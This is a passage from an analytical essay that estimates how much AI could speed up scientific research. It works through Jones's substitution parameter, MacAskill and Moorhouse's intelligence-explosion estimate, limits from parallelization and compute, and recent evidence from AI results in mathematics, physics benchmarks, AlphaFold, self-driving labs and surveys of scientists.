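In his main example, machines account for a third of research spending, based on official statistics showing that about two-thirds goes to people. When the laboratory divides its budget in the best way and *θ* is −1, the machine tasks also take a third of the time. If machines became infinitely good at these tasks, that third would disappear, making research 1.5 times as fast. This would also free a third of the budget, so the laboratory could spend 1.5 times as much on the human tasks and finish them 1.5 times as fast. Together, these gains would make research 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

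Even this overstates AI's effect, since much of the money that doesn't go to people pays for buildings, materials and instruments. If AI covers only half of the tasks machines now do, it can eliminate a sixth of the time and free a sixth of the budget. The speed-up is then 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

A factor of 1.44 would still matter a lot over a long period. If it raised annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent, productivity after 150 years would be about 47 times its starting level, instead of 15 times.

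We can rearrange Jones's results into one formula:

speed-up factor = [1 − *s*(1 − *k*^(−*b*))]^(−1/*b*), where *b* = *θ*/(*θ* − 1).

Here *s* is the share of current spending that goes to tasks AI improves or takes over, and *k* is how many times as much of that work a dollar then buys. If *k* is unlimited, the factor is (1 − *s*)^(−1/*b*). For *θ* = −1, *b* is one half and the exponent is −2.

Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at all the machine tasks and also takes over a quarter of the work people do now. Then *s* is 1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2, and the factor is (1/2)^(−2) = 4. If AI instead takes over 90 per cent of the human work, *s* is 14/15 and the factor is 15² = 225. The table shows how these limits change with *θ*.

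| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely good | *θ* = −0.5 | *θ* = −1 | *θ* = −2 | *θ* = minus infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of present machine tasks | 1.7 | 1.44 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| All present machine tasks | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Those and 25% of human tasks | 8 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Those and 90% of human tasks | 3,375 | 225 | 58 | 15 |

The factor of 225 is an upper limit that no real machine would reach. If AI cut the cost of the same tasks by a factor of 100 instead of to zero, the speed-up would be 39, and if it cut the cost by a factor of ten, about 8. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. With *θ* = −1, research can't become ten times as fast until AI takes over about half of the present human work, however good it is at the rest.

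### How well do we know θ?

Jones relies partly on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They compared teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields to see whether the strongest or weakest members mattered more for the team's results. In the median field, *θ* was about −1. But they measured differences between people, and nobody knows whether a shortage of equipment holds back a brilliant machine the way a weak colleague holds back a good scientist.

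He also points out that computers can now do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If such calculations took up 1 per cent of research spending, cutting their cost to a millionth would speed up research by only 15 per cent, even with *θ* at zero. A small benefit from improving one task may therefore mean only that the task was a small part of the work.

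### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a much higher estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They think AI would probably bring at least a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

Their calculation starts from the point when AI systems together do as much research thinking as all human researchers. They estimate that each year, running an AI of a given ability was becoming about ten times as efficient, and the computing power available to run such systems was growing 2.5-fold. Total AI thinking was therefore growing about 25-fold a year, compared with 4 per cent for human research. In their conservative scenario, growth slows to fivefold a year, which multiplies AI research effort by about ten million in a decade.

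They then apply the research production function, with *λ* at 0.75 and 1 − *φ* at 2.4, values based on Bloom and colleagues' estimates. To make progress ten times as fast immediately, research effort has to rise 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5 times. To sustain that pace as problems get harder, effort also has to grow ten times as fast as usual, by 40 per cent a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years. The total increase needed is about 620 times, far below ten million. On these assumptions, the conservative scenario produces about 300 years of progress in the decade.

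Human research effort growing at 4 per cent a year would take about 410 years to rise ten-million-fold. Historical trends therefore support an eventual lead of roughly 410 years, provided that more thinking is worth as much as more research of the usual kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that three-quarters of the lead would come in the first ten years, but this requires *λ* to stay near 0.75 while effort grows far beyond anything researchers have observed.

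"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates a tenfold speed-up by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later, and the first astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929. The paper uses this example mainly to show how little time governments would have to make decisions, but it also helps check the estimate. Engineers would have had to build the Hanford reactors in weeks, and a drug treatment that takes a year would have had to show its effect in five weeks. A tenfold average is therefore believable only if other fields advance much more than ten times as fast or researchers find quicker ways to build and test.

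MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that speed-ups would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science far ahead of drug development and particle physics. But they give three reasons why physical limits would not prevent a century of progress in a decade. First, the slowest fields don't determine the average. Second, AI could plan each experiment with the equivalent of an enormous amount of human thought and replace some experiments with simulations. Third, AI could train on a subject for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes and combine knowledge from many fields.

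They give equipment and physical labour a weight of 30 per cent and thinking 70 per cent. An immediate tenfold speed-up then requires 80 times as much thinking instead of 21.5 times. However, their formula sets *θ* at zero, so enough thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment. The next table keeps their weights and *λ* but changes *θ*. It shows the effect of ten million times as much thinking before problems get harder, if the physical inputs stay the same.

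| *θ* | Initial speed-up factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,700 |
| −0.2 | 65 |
| −1 | 2.5 |

This number accounts for most of the difference between a revolution and a modest improvement. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a formula in which each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the rate of progress. Under that formula, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress about 13 times as fast at first, and they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade would no longer be clear.

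Their estimate is easier to defend if the physical inputs grow too. They expect AI-controlled robots eventually to build factories, power stations and more robots, so that industrial output doubles every few years or even months. People would have to build the first robots, so this growth would start gradually. If a laboratory can expand its equipment as quickly as its thinking, the ceiling in the table no longer applies, though the laboratory still has to wait for any experiment that takes a fixed time.

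### How many researchers can work at once?

Phil Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) challenges the assumption that doubling the number of researchers always raises the rate of progress by the same percentage. Trammell imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many join the team, they can't finish in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process.

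In his model, useful research effort equals the effort available, up to the amount that current methods can divide among people or machines and put back together. If the number of AI researchers grows 1,000-fold but a field can use only 20 times as much effort as before, then with *λ* at 0.75, progress becomes 9 times as fast instead of 178 times.

Better methods can raise this limit. Automated researchers can start with the same knowledge and share results immediately, so Trammell expects a large one-off gain when they replace people. He thinks shortages of researchers have usually mattered more than this limit, and that automating research would probably still cause explosive progress. But the limit has to keep rising as the number of researchers grows. Copies of one system also tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly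 than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed.

Nobody has measured how quickly the limit rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. His argument applies much less to making researchers more able than to adding more of them, because one better researcher doesn't need to divide the work.

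### Computing power as a limit on AI research

AI research needs little physical labour, but it needs computing power for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) analyses how fast AI software could improve if thinking became unlimited while computing power stayed the same. It gives thinking and computing equal weight and uses a parameter that works like Jones's *θ*. The highest possible speed-up factor is then 2^(−1/*θ*).

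| *θ* | Highest speed-up factor with fixed computing power |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 |

Economists' estimates for labour and capital in other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit between roughly 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI have used an estimate of −0.4 from American manufacturing to argue that a shortage of computing power would soon stop AI research from accelerating.

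Forethought considers a value between −0.2 and 0 more likely for AI research. Its best argument is that the economic estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so nobody should rely on them for a millionfold change. Those data also reflect the effect of adding workers rather than making them cleverer. In addition, more efficient software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Critics may answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative. Forethought replies that software kept improving over the previous decade even though the largest models grew faster than the world's supply of computing power, which made such experiments scarcer.

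Forethought's argument for rejecting values below about −0.3 is less convincing. It finds a limit of less than tenfold implausible, but the two sides disagree about that limit. Its overall estimate is a cautious 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could provide the equivalent of 100,000 times as much computing power for training within a year.

Even with enough computing power, AI research would keep accelerating only if improvements in software outpaced the growing difficulty of finding more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures this by how many times software efficiency doubles each time total past research doubles. If that number is above one, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. The central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, so each doubling would take about 82 per cent as long as the one before.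 But the plausible range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, and at 0.8 each doubling would take about 19 per cent longer than the one before. The data therefore favour acceleration but don't rule out a slowdown. Forethought adds that training each new system could take months, though more efficient training might shorten this.

Thorstad doubts that such acceleration could last. He thinks predicting it is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. One of his arguments amounts to Amdahl's law, which says that if a tenth of a process can't go faster, the whole process can speed up at most tenfold. This is a good objection to the prediction he is criticizing, that machines will become thousands of times as intelligent within months, but it carries little weight against Amodei's estimate of about a tenfold speed-up in biology.

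Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. For chess, this depends on the scale, because players' ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. As with transistors, whether progress seems to be slowing depends largely on the choice of measure.

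### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Estimated speed-up factor | How much other inputs limit progress | Can research be redesigned? | Who does the physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | From 1.44 to at most 225, depending on what AI can do | Strongly (*θ* = −1) | No | People and present equipment |
| Amodei | At least 10 in biology | Strongly at first, then less | Yes | People and robots, which AI directs |
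| MacAskill and Moorhouse | More than 10, and about 30 in their conservative scenario | Weakly (*θ* = 0) | Yes | People, then mostly robots |
| Forethought, on computing | A ceiling of 32 or more in AI research | Weakly (*θ* from −0.2 to 0) | Yes | Hardly any is needed |

Much of the disagreement about *θ* is about whether research can be reorganised. Jones assumes that the list of tasks stays the same, so even an AI that designs experiments brilliantly must wait for the usual number of them to be run. Forethought cites economic research suggesting that labour and capital replace each other more easily over long periods, because people invent methods that use more of whatever has become cheap. An AI might reorganise software research within weeks, but redesigning a drug trial also requires regulators to accept the new design.

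Over a longer period, the speed-up therefore tends to grow as researchers find ways around their limits, but it also tends to shrink as the easier problems run out.

The estimates also depend on how we combine fields. Suppose that half of all fields go 100 times as fast and the other half 1.2 times. MacAskill and Moorhouse would take something like the ordinary average, which is 51. Jones argues that the economy needs many technologies at once, so the slow ones hold it back. His argument favors the harmonic mean, which is 2.4. The ordinary average suits a count of discoveries, but Jones's approach is probably closer for living standards, because people can't replace a missing cancer drug with a better theorem. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge part of this problem when they note that an industry that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did.

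For the first few years in a laboratory science, a speed-up of about 1.5 to 4 times seems better supported than one of 10 times or more, because instruments, trials and rules would have had little time to change and AI would probably still leave much of the physical work to people. A much larger speed-up is possible over several decades, but nobody has measured *θ* over such a period.

### A worked estimate for one field

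The procedure below uses research on new battery materials as an example. The numbers are illustrative, and anyone applying the procedure should replace them with figures from real budgets and schedules.

1. Choose a measure of progress and a period, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram over the next ten years.
2. Divide present spending among the tasks, and estimate the share *s* on work that the more capable inventor would do. Here it covers designing materials, running simulations and analysing results, and ranges from 0.3 to 0.7.
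3. Estimate *k*, how many times as much of that work a dollar would buy. The range here is 10 to 1,000. Jones suggests using tests that compare AI systems with people on individual tasks, but average scores can mislead. A system that gets each of ten essential steps right 90 per cent of the time completes all ten only 35 per cent of the time.
4. Choose a range for *θ*. From −2 to −0.5 is reasonable if the methods of research stay much the same.
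5. Put the low, middle and high values into the formula, then change one input at a time to see which matters most.

| Inputs | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|
| All low (*s* = 0.3, *k* = 10, *θ* = −2) | 1.5 |
| All middle (*s* = 0.5, *k* = 100, *θ* = −1) | 3.3 |
| All high (*s* = 0.7, *k* = 1,000, *θ* = −0.5) | 20 |
| Middle, but *s* from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.9 to 7.3 |
| Middle, but *k* from 10 to 1,000 | 2.3 to 3.8 |
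| Middle, but *θ* from −2 to −0.5 | 2.6 to 4.5 |

The share *s* affects the estimated speed-up most, so it needs the most careful measurement. The estimate changes little whether an AI is 100 or 1,000 times as good as a person at designing materials.

6. Compare the result with the serial time. In the earlier battery example, a project lasted 20 months and the cells spent 12 of them charging and discharging. If each material builds on the results for the last, the field can't go more than 20/12, or 1.7, times as fast until somebody shortens that test. A factor of 3.3 would require a test of about six months, even if everything else took no time. If the materials don't depend on each other, the laboratory can test more of them at once, and this limit is much weaker.
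7. Allow for problems getting harder. Suppose that batteries normally improve by 5 per cent a year and that progress starts 3.3 times as fast. If each one per cent of improvement lowers research productivity by 0.2 per cent, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips, the factor averages 3.0 over ten years. If it lowers productivity by 1 per cent, the average is 2.3, and if by 3 per cent, 1.7. An inventor who keeps becoming more capable could offset some of this decline.
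8. To estimate when people will benefit, add the time for development and adoption.

For this imaginary field, a middle estimate of the speed-up over the decade is a little over twofold if researchers find a faster test. If they don't, the estimate is at most 1.7-fold where each material depends on the one before it.

### Common mistakes

- **Counting tasks instead of spending or time.** In one of Jones's examples, machines do half of the tasks but account for only a third of the spending.
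- **Extending a small effect to a large change.** If machines account for a third of spending, making them 1 per cent better speeds up research by about a third of 1 per cent. If that elasticity stayed the same, machines 1,000 times as good would make research ten times as fast. With *θ* at −1, the factor is only 2.2, because the elasticity falls as machines improve.
- **Treating a ceiling as a forecast.** Jones's 225 assumes infinite ability at every machine task and at 90 per cent of the human ones.
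- **Counting the same limit twice.** A low *θ* may already reflect the time that researchers spend waiting for experiments. Multiplying the result by a further penalty for waiting would then make the estimate too low.
- **Counting the same advantage twice.** If a higher *θ* already allows for redesigned experiments, a higher *s* for the same reason would make the estimate too high.
- **Applying one field's result to all technology.** A factor for software says little about steelmaking, where tests take longer and equipment costs far more.

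## Checking the estimate in fields where AI systems do research

Current AI systems are the closest we have to a direct test of the estimate, because they already outperform the best people at some kinds of thinking. If thinking is the main limit only where research consists almost entirely of thinking, the gains should be largest in mathematics and shrink as experiments, approvals and production take up more of the work. In the earlier examples of Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup was 20 times for a field that is 95 per cent thinking and 1.67 times for a laboratory project that is 40 per cent thinking.

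### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not yet released. They solve or make progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three withdrawn preprints and a construction that the other two relied on.

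*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to a single AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as web search and run programs. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so the model made headway on roughly one in eleven. If the failures took as much computing as the successes, each success took the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, including the failed attempts.

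Nobody could have made that calculation without knowing the number of failures. In August OpenAI had announced solutions to ten long-open problems, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000. But the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success, as Willison (2026) pointed out.

AI systems have also solved some famous problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down after a finite time. An OpenAI model proved that they can. Noahpinion cites the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when polynomial formulas can be run backwards, which an AI model disproved.

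These results are strong evidence that human ability was the limit on at least some problems. The Navier–Stokes problem, for example, had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000, so it did not lack attention. For less famous problems, the obstacle may have been a shortage of people. If a problem has only three specialists and none has time for it, an agent of ordinary ability might be able to solve it. The models could also draw on the recent literature, and some of their proofs may depend on techniques that nobody had in 1980, so an equally able mind might not have found those proofs then.

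We can't convert the October release into a speed-up factor without knowing when mathematicians would have solved the same problems. But even in mathematics, steps other than solving the problem now take more of the time. According to Noahpinion, the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution to the Jacobian conjecture. If reading one manuscript properly takes two weeks, reading the whole release would take one mathematician about 30 years. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI plans to pay for workshops on understanding such results, and that the mathematicians advising it called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

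The number of solved problems is also a poor measure of their value. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of open problems that mathematicians have graded by significance for this reason. Even a result that matters greatly to mathematicians may hardly affect technology. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and computer scientists long assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. Suppose a new method lowered it from 2 to 1.9992. For a billion numbers, this would save less than 2 per cent of the steps, even if each step were as quick as before. To halve the number of steps, the list would need more than 10³⁷⁶ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Such a method would overturn an assumption behind many other theorems, but it would make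 no noticeable difference to programmers.

### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physics also needs little equipment, yet AI has had less effect on it than on mathematics. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or less, and physicists in neighbouring fields much longer. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of $2.33. It seemed at first to have failed several of those 49, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions.

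Despite this, Chandra and colleagues know of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an agent working alone. They explain that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research. Physicists first have to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into something they can calculate. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier problem that is just as interesting. Agents are poor at switching problems like this, and when asked for new ones they tend to dwell on details that physicists find dull. The researchers stress that these are unmeasured impressions.

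Schwartz, a physicist who works with Anthropic's Claude, had a similar experience. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how he let the model look for problems that suited it. It found applications for his type of calculation in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Many of these applications were correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts in those fields steered the work towards questions they cared about.

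The formula based on Jones's model shows how a nearly perfect score can bring only a modest speed-up. If a physicist's day costs $400, a dollar buys about 170 times as much calculation from GPT-6 Astra as from the physicist. If such calculations take up 30 per cent of a field's spending and *θ* is −1, research goes 1.9 times as fast. Even if the calculations were free, it would go only 2.0 times as fast. Much of the remaining work is also thinking, so an inventor who is far better at one kind of thinking may still be limited by another. Choosing problems may not be the only obstacle, because some questions in fundamental physics also need new measurements.

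The same experiment allows a rare comparison of better thinking with more thinking. The next table shows the results with web access. The token count covers everything each agent wrote while working on the problems, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| Agent's model | Problems solved out of 50 | Tokens written (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 7.2 |
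| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 23.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 9.7 |

DeepSeek's model wrote 25 times as much as GPT-6 Astra but solved little more than half as many problems. None of the other agents solved a problem that GPT-6 Astra missed, so a team of all five would have solved no more of them than GPT-6 Astra alone. On these problems, the quality of an agent's work mattered much more than the quantity. But each agent tried the set only once, and Chandra and colleagues expect that feedback from a physicist would substantially improve even the weakest agents.

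### AlphaFold and what followed

Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and measuring one shape could take biologists months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of these shapes almost as accurately as experiments could. By 2022 the company had published more than 200 million predictions, about a thousand times the number of shapes biologists had measured in half a century. Two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

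Drug discovery has not sped up nearly as much. Hall explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a computer can check a proof against formal rules, whereas researchers must use a living system to test a prediction about what a protein does. Finding a protein's structure is also only one of many steps. According to Jones, designers of a cancer drug must also learn how cells modify the protein, find a compound that disrupts it without serious side effects, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. If finding structures accounted for 5 per cent of the cost of drug research and *θ* were −1, making that step free would speed up the research by only about 11 per cent.

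Predictions can also be wrong or useless. In 2023 DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystal structures, which it presented as a huge expansion of the materials known to humanity. Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* reports that materials scientists who analysed the structures found they were "mostly junk". More candidates don't speed up a field much if researchers still need slow tests to find the few good ones, as Scannell and Bosley argued about drugs.

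### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, an AI system chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the system uses the result to choose the next one. This removes much of the labour and waiting between experiments, but each experiment still takes as long as the chemistry or biology requires.

An early example was the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the results in 2024 and concluded that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials. Its software had misinterpreted some of the measurements.

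In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory that makes proteins without living cells, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. This problem suits automation unusually well, because each reaction takes only hours and robots can run hundreds side by side. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories, told Hall that real-world automation is still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, that work with animals is much harder, and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

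In the earlier formula, *m* is the factor by which better thinking divides the time for building, observing and waiting. Self-driving laboratories suggest that *m* can be large for short experiments that can run in parallel. It is still close to one for trials in which treatment lasts months, such as the rentosertib trial.

### Scientists' reports of their own work

The most direct evidence on changes across science comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The researchers reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research. If they previously worked 40 hours a week, they can now do the same work in about 33, which would make them about 1.2 times as productive.

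That factor may be too high. Codreanu told Hall that among scientists who save time with AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. If the seven-hour saving doesn't account for checking, and checking takes a quarter of it, the factor falls to about 1.15. Hall also notes that the researchers recruited respondents through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented.

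About 41 per cent of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. We would expect these results in the hypothetical laboratory with too many designs and too little equipment. The survey did not measure whether scientists with more hypotheses to choose from ran more successful experiments.

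Records of what scientists ask AI to do show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), use relative to the number of researchers was high in mathematics, statistics and computer science, and low in laboratory chemistry and medicine. Gathering data takes 29 per cent of the time scientists spend on research tasks but accounted for about 12 per cent of the sessions. Scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks least suited to AI, which includes most physical work.

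Jones is a lead author on the Anthropic study, which also models how much faster research could become. In statistics and computer science, present AI could roughly double output, and automating every step that isn't physical could multiply it by up to 15 or 16. These scenarios depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed such gains. In the formula with *θ* at −1, a factor of 16 would require AI to do three-quarters of the work, measured by spending, at no cost.

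Scientists expect more from AI than the savings they report. In a survey that Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report in *Science at the Frontier*, 98 per cent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* points out that the question was about a hypothetical discovery ten years away, so the answers don't show that research has accelerated.

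A field also doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its scientists do. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that AI tools help individual careers while narrowing the range of subjects that scientists study. If more scientists crowd into the same subjects, *λ* falls, and each extra hour of research adds less.

### Why the comparison is not a clean test

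The gains broadly follow the predicted order. Mathematics has changed most, and laboratory science much less. Programming falls between them, since AI has greatly increased the amount of code people write but raised software releases by only 30 per cent. But mathematics differs from biology in more than the share of time spent thinking, so other differences could also explain the order.

Fields differ in how easily people can check results. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding correct answers, which works best where a program can mark the answer, as it can with proofs and code. AI may therefore be ahead in mathematics because this training made it better at mathematics, rather than because mathematics needs almost no experiments. Theoretical physics partly supports this explanation, since agents excel at calculations with definite answers and seem weak at judging which questions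 matter. Fields such as philosophy and history would be a useful test, because they need few experiments but programs can't mark their answers.

AI systems also differ from human inventors in several ways at once. OpenAI could run its model on 4,000 problems, more than any mathematician could attempt in a lifetime. No physicist knows enough to try more than a fraction of the 50 physics problems, but GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of them even without access to the web, apparently because it had memorised much of the literature. Its success therefore reflects broader knowledge as well as better reasoning. A fairer test of quality would give several models the same literature, computing budget and number of attempts, then compare how far each advances a field over a year.

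The choice of problems and selective publicity both make AI look more useful for research in general than it is. The physics problems had to have answers the researchers could verify, and important open questions were excluded because their contributors would have wanted to publish the answers. Companies also have reason to publicise successes more than failures. But these systems are not yet far more capable than people at every part of research, so the present gains probably understate what the inventor in the estimate could do.

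### Why has the economy changed so little?

Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, argued in a 2026 essay that AI is now smarter than people in most ways, yet life has gone on much as before. Productivity growth has been fairly strong but not remarkable, and AI has not significantly disrupted employment.

The AI researcher François Chollet suggests that intelligence has diminishing returns. He thinks of it as the efficiency with which a mind turns information into useful skill, and he thinks this efficiency has an upper limit. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, which matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. Machines also have more speed and memory than people, but he thinks people can get most of these advantages from tools. The recent results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with his view of tools, because mathematicians had computers, libraries and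 each other for the 87 years in which nobody settled the Jacobian conjecture. Chollet could reply that the machine succeeded through speed and memory rather than intelligence. His claim about intelligence could then still be right, but the speed-up factor would change little, because it counts speed and memory as well as intelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise irreducible uncertainty, the part of an outcome that nobody could predict from the available information. They think trained people are already close to the limit it sets in many important tasks, and they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, makes a related argument that in research a better reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts, but new facts have to come from observation or experiment. His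 argument resembles Kelly's objection to thinkism and fits the contrast between mathematics and biology well.

Ruxandra Teslo blames institutional friction, such as governance, for the slow economic impact. The scientists' growing backlogs only partly fit her explanation, because while some experiments are waiting for approval or money, others just take a long time.

Perhaps too little time has passed for large effects to appear. GPT-6 Astra dates from September 2026, so no drug that it helped to discover could have completed its trials, and few companies have had time to reorganise around it. Factory owners took decades to get the main benefits of electric motors. This explanation is hard to test now because, if it is right, the early effects would be small however large the eventual effect is.

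The explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to intelligence | Each new generation of models adds less, even in mathematics | New models keep solving important problems that older models and teams of people could not |
| Irreducible uncertainty | AI keeps improving at proofs and code, but its forecasts of elections level off near those of the best human teams | AI clearly beats those teams over many elections |
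| Institutional friction | Output rises quickly where rules or organisations change, even with the same models | Places that remove the obstacles see little improvement |
| Too little time | Benefits grow for years, even if models stop improving | Industries that reorganised around AI years earlier still show no gain |

Smith expects large gains even if Chollet is right, because people can build more data centres and robots if they pay for them, whereas the supply of human researchers depends on the birth rate. He also suggests that some parts of nature follow regularities that are too complicated for people to understand or explain to each other, but that AI could learn and use. He calls these "cloud laws" and gives human language as an example, since AI can write fluently although linguists never found simple rules that fully describe how people communicate. Protein folding may be another,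 because AlphaFold predicts proteins' shapes without giving biologists a short set of rules for working them out. If plasmas or new materials behave the same way, AI could make progress on problems where more human researchers would have achieved little. Engineers would still have to collect the measurements the AI learns from, and then build and test what it proposes.
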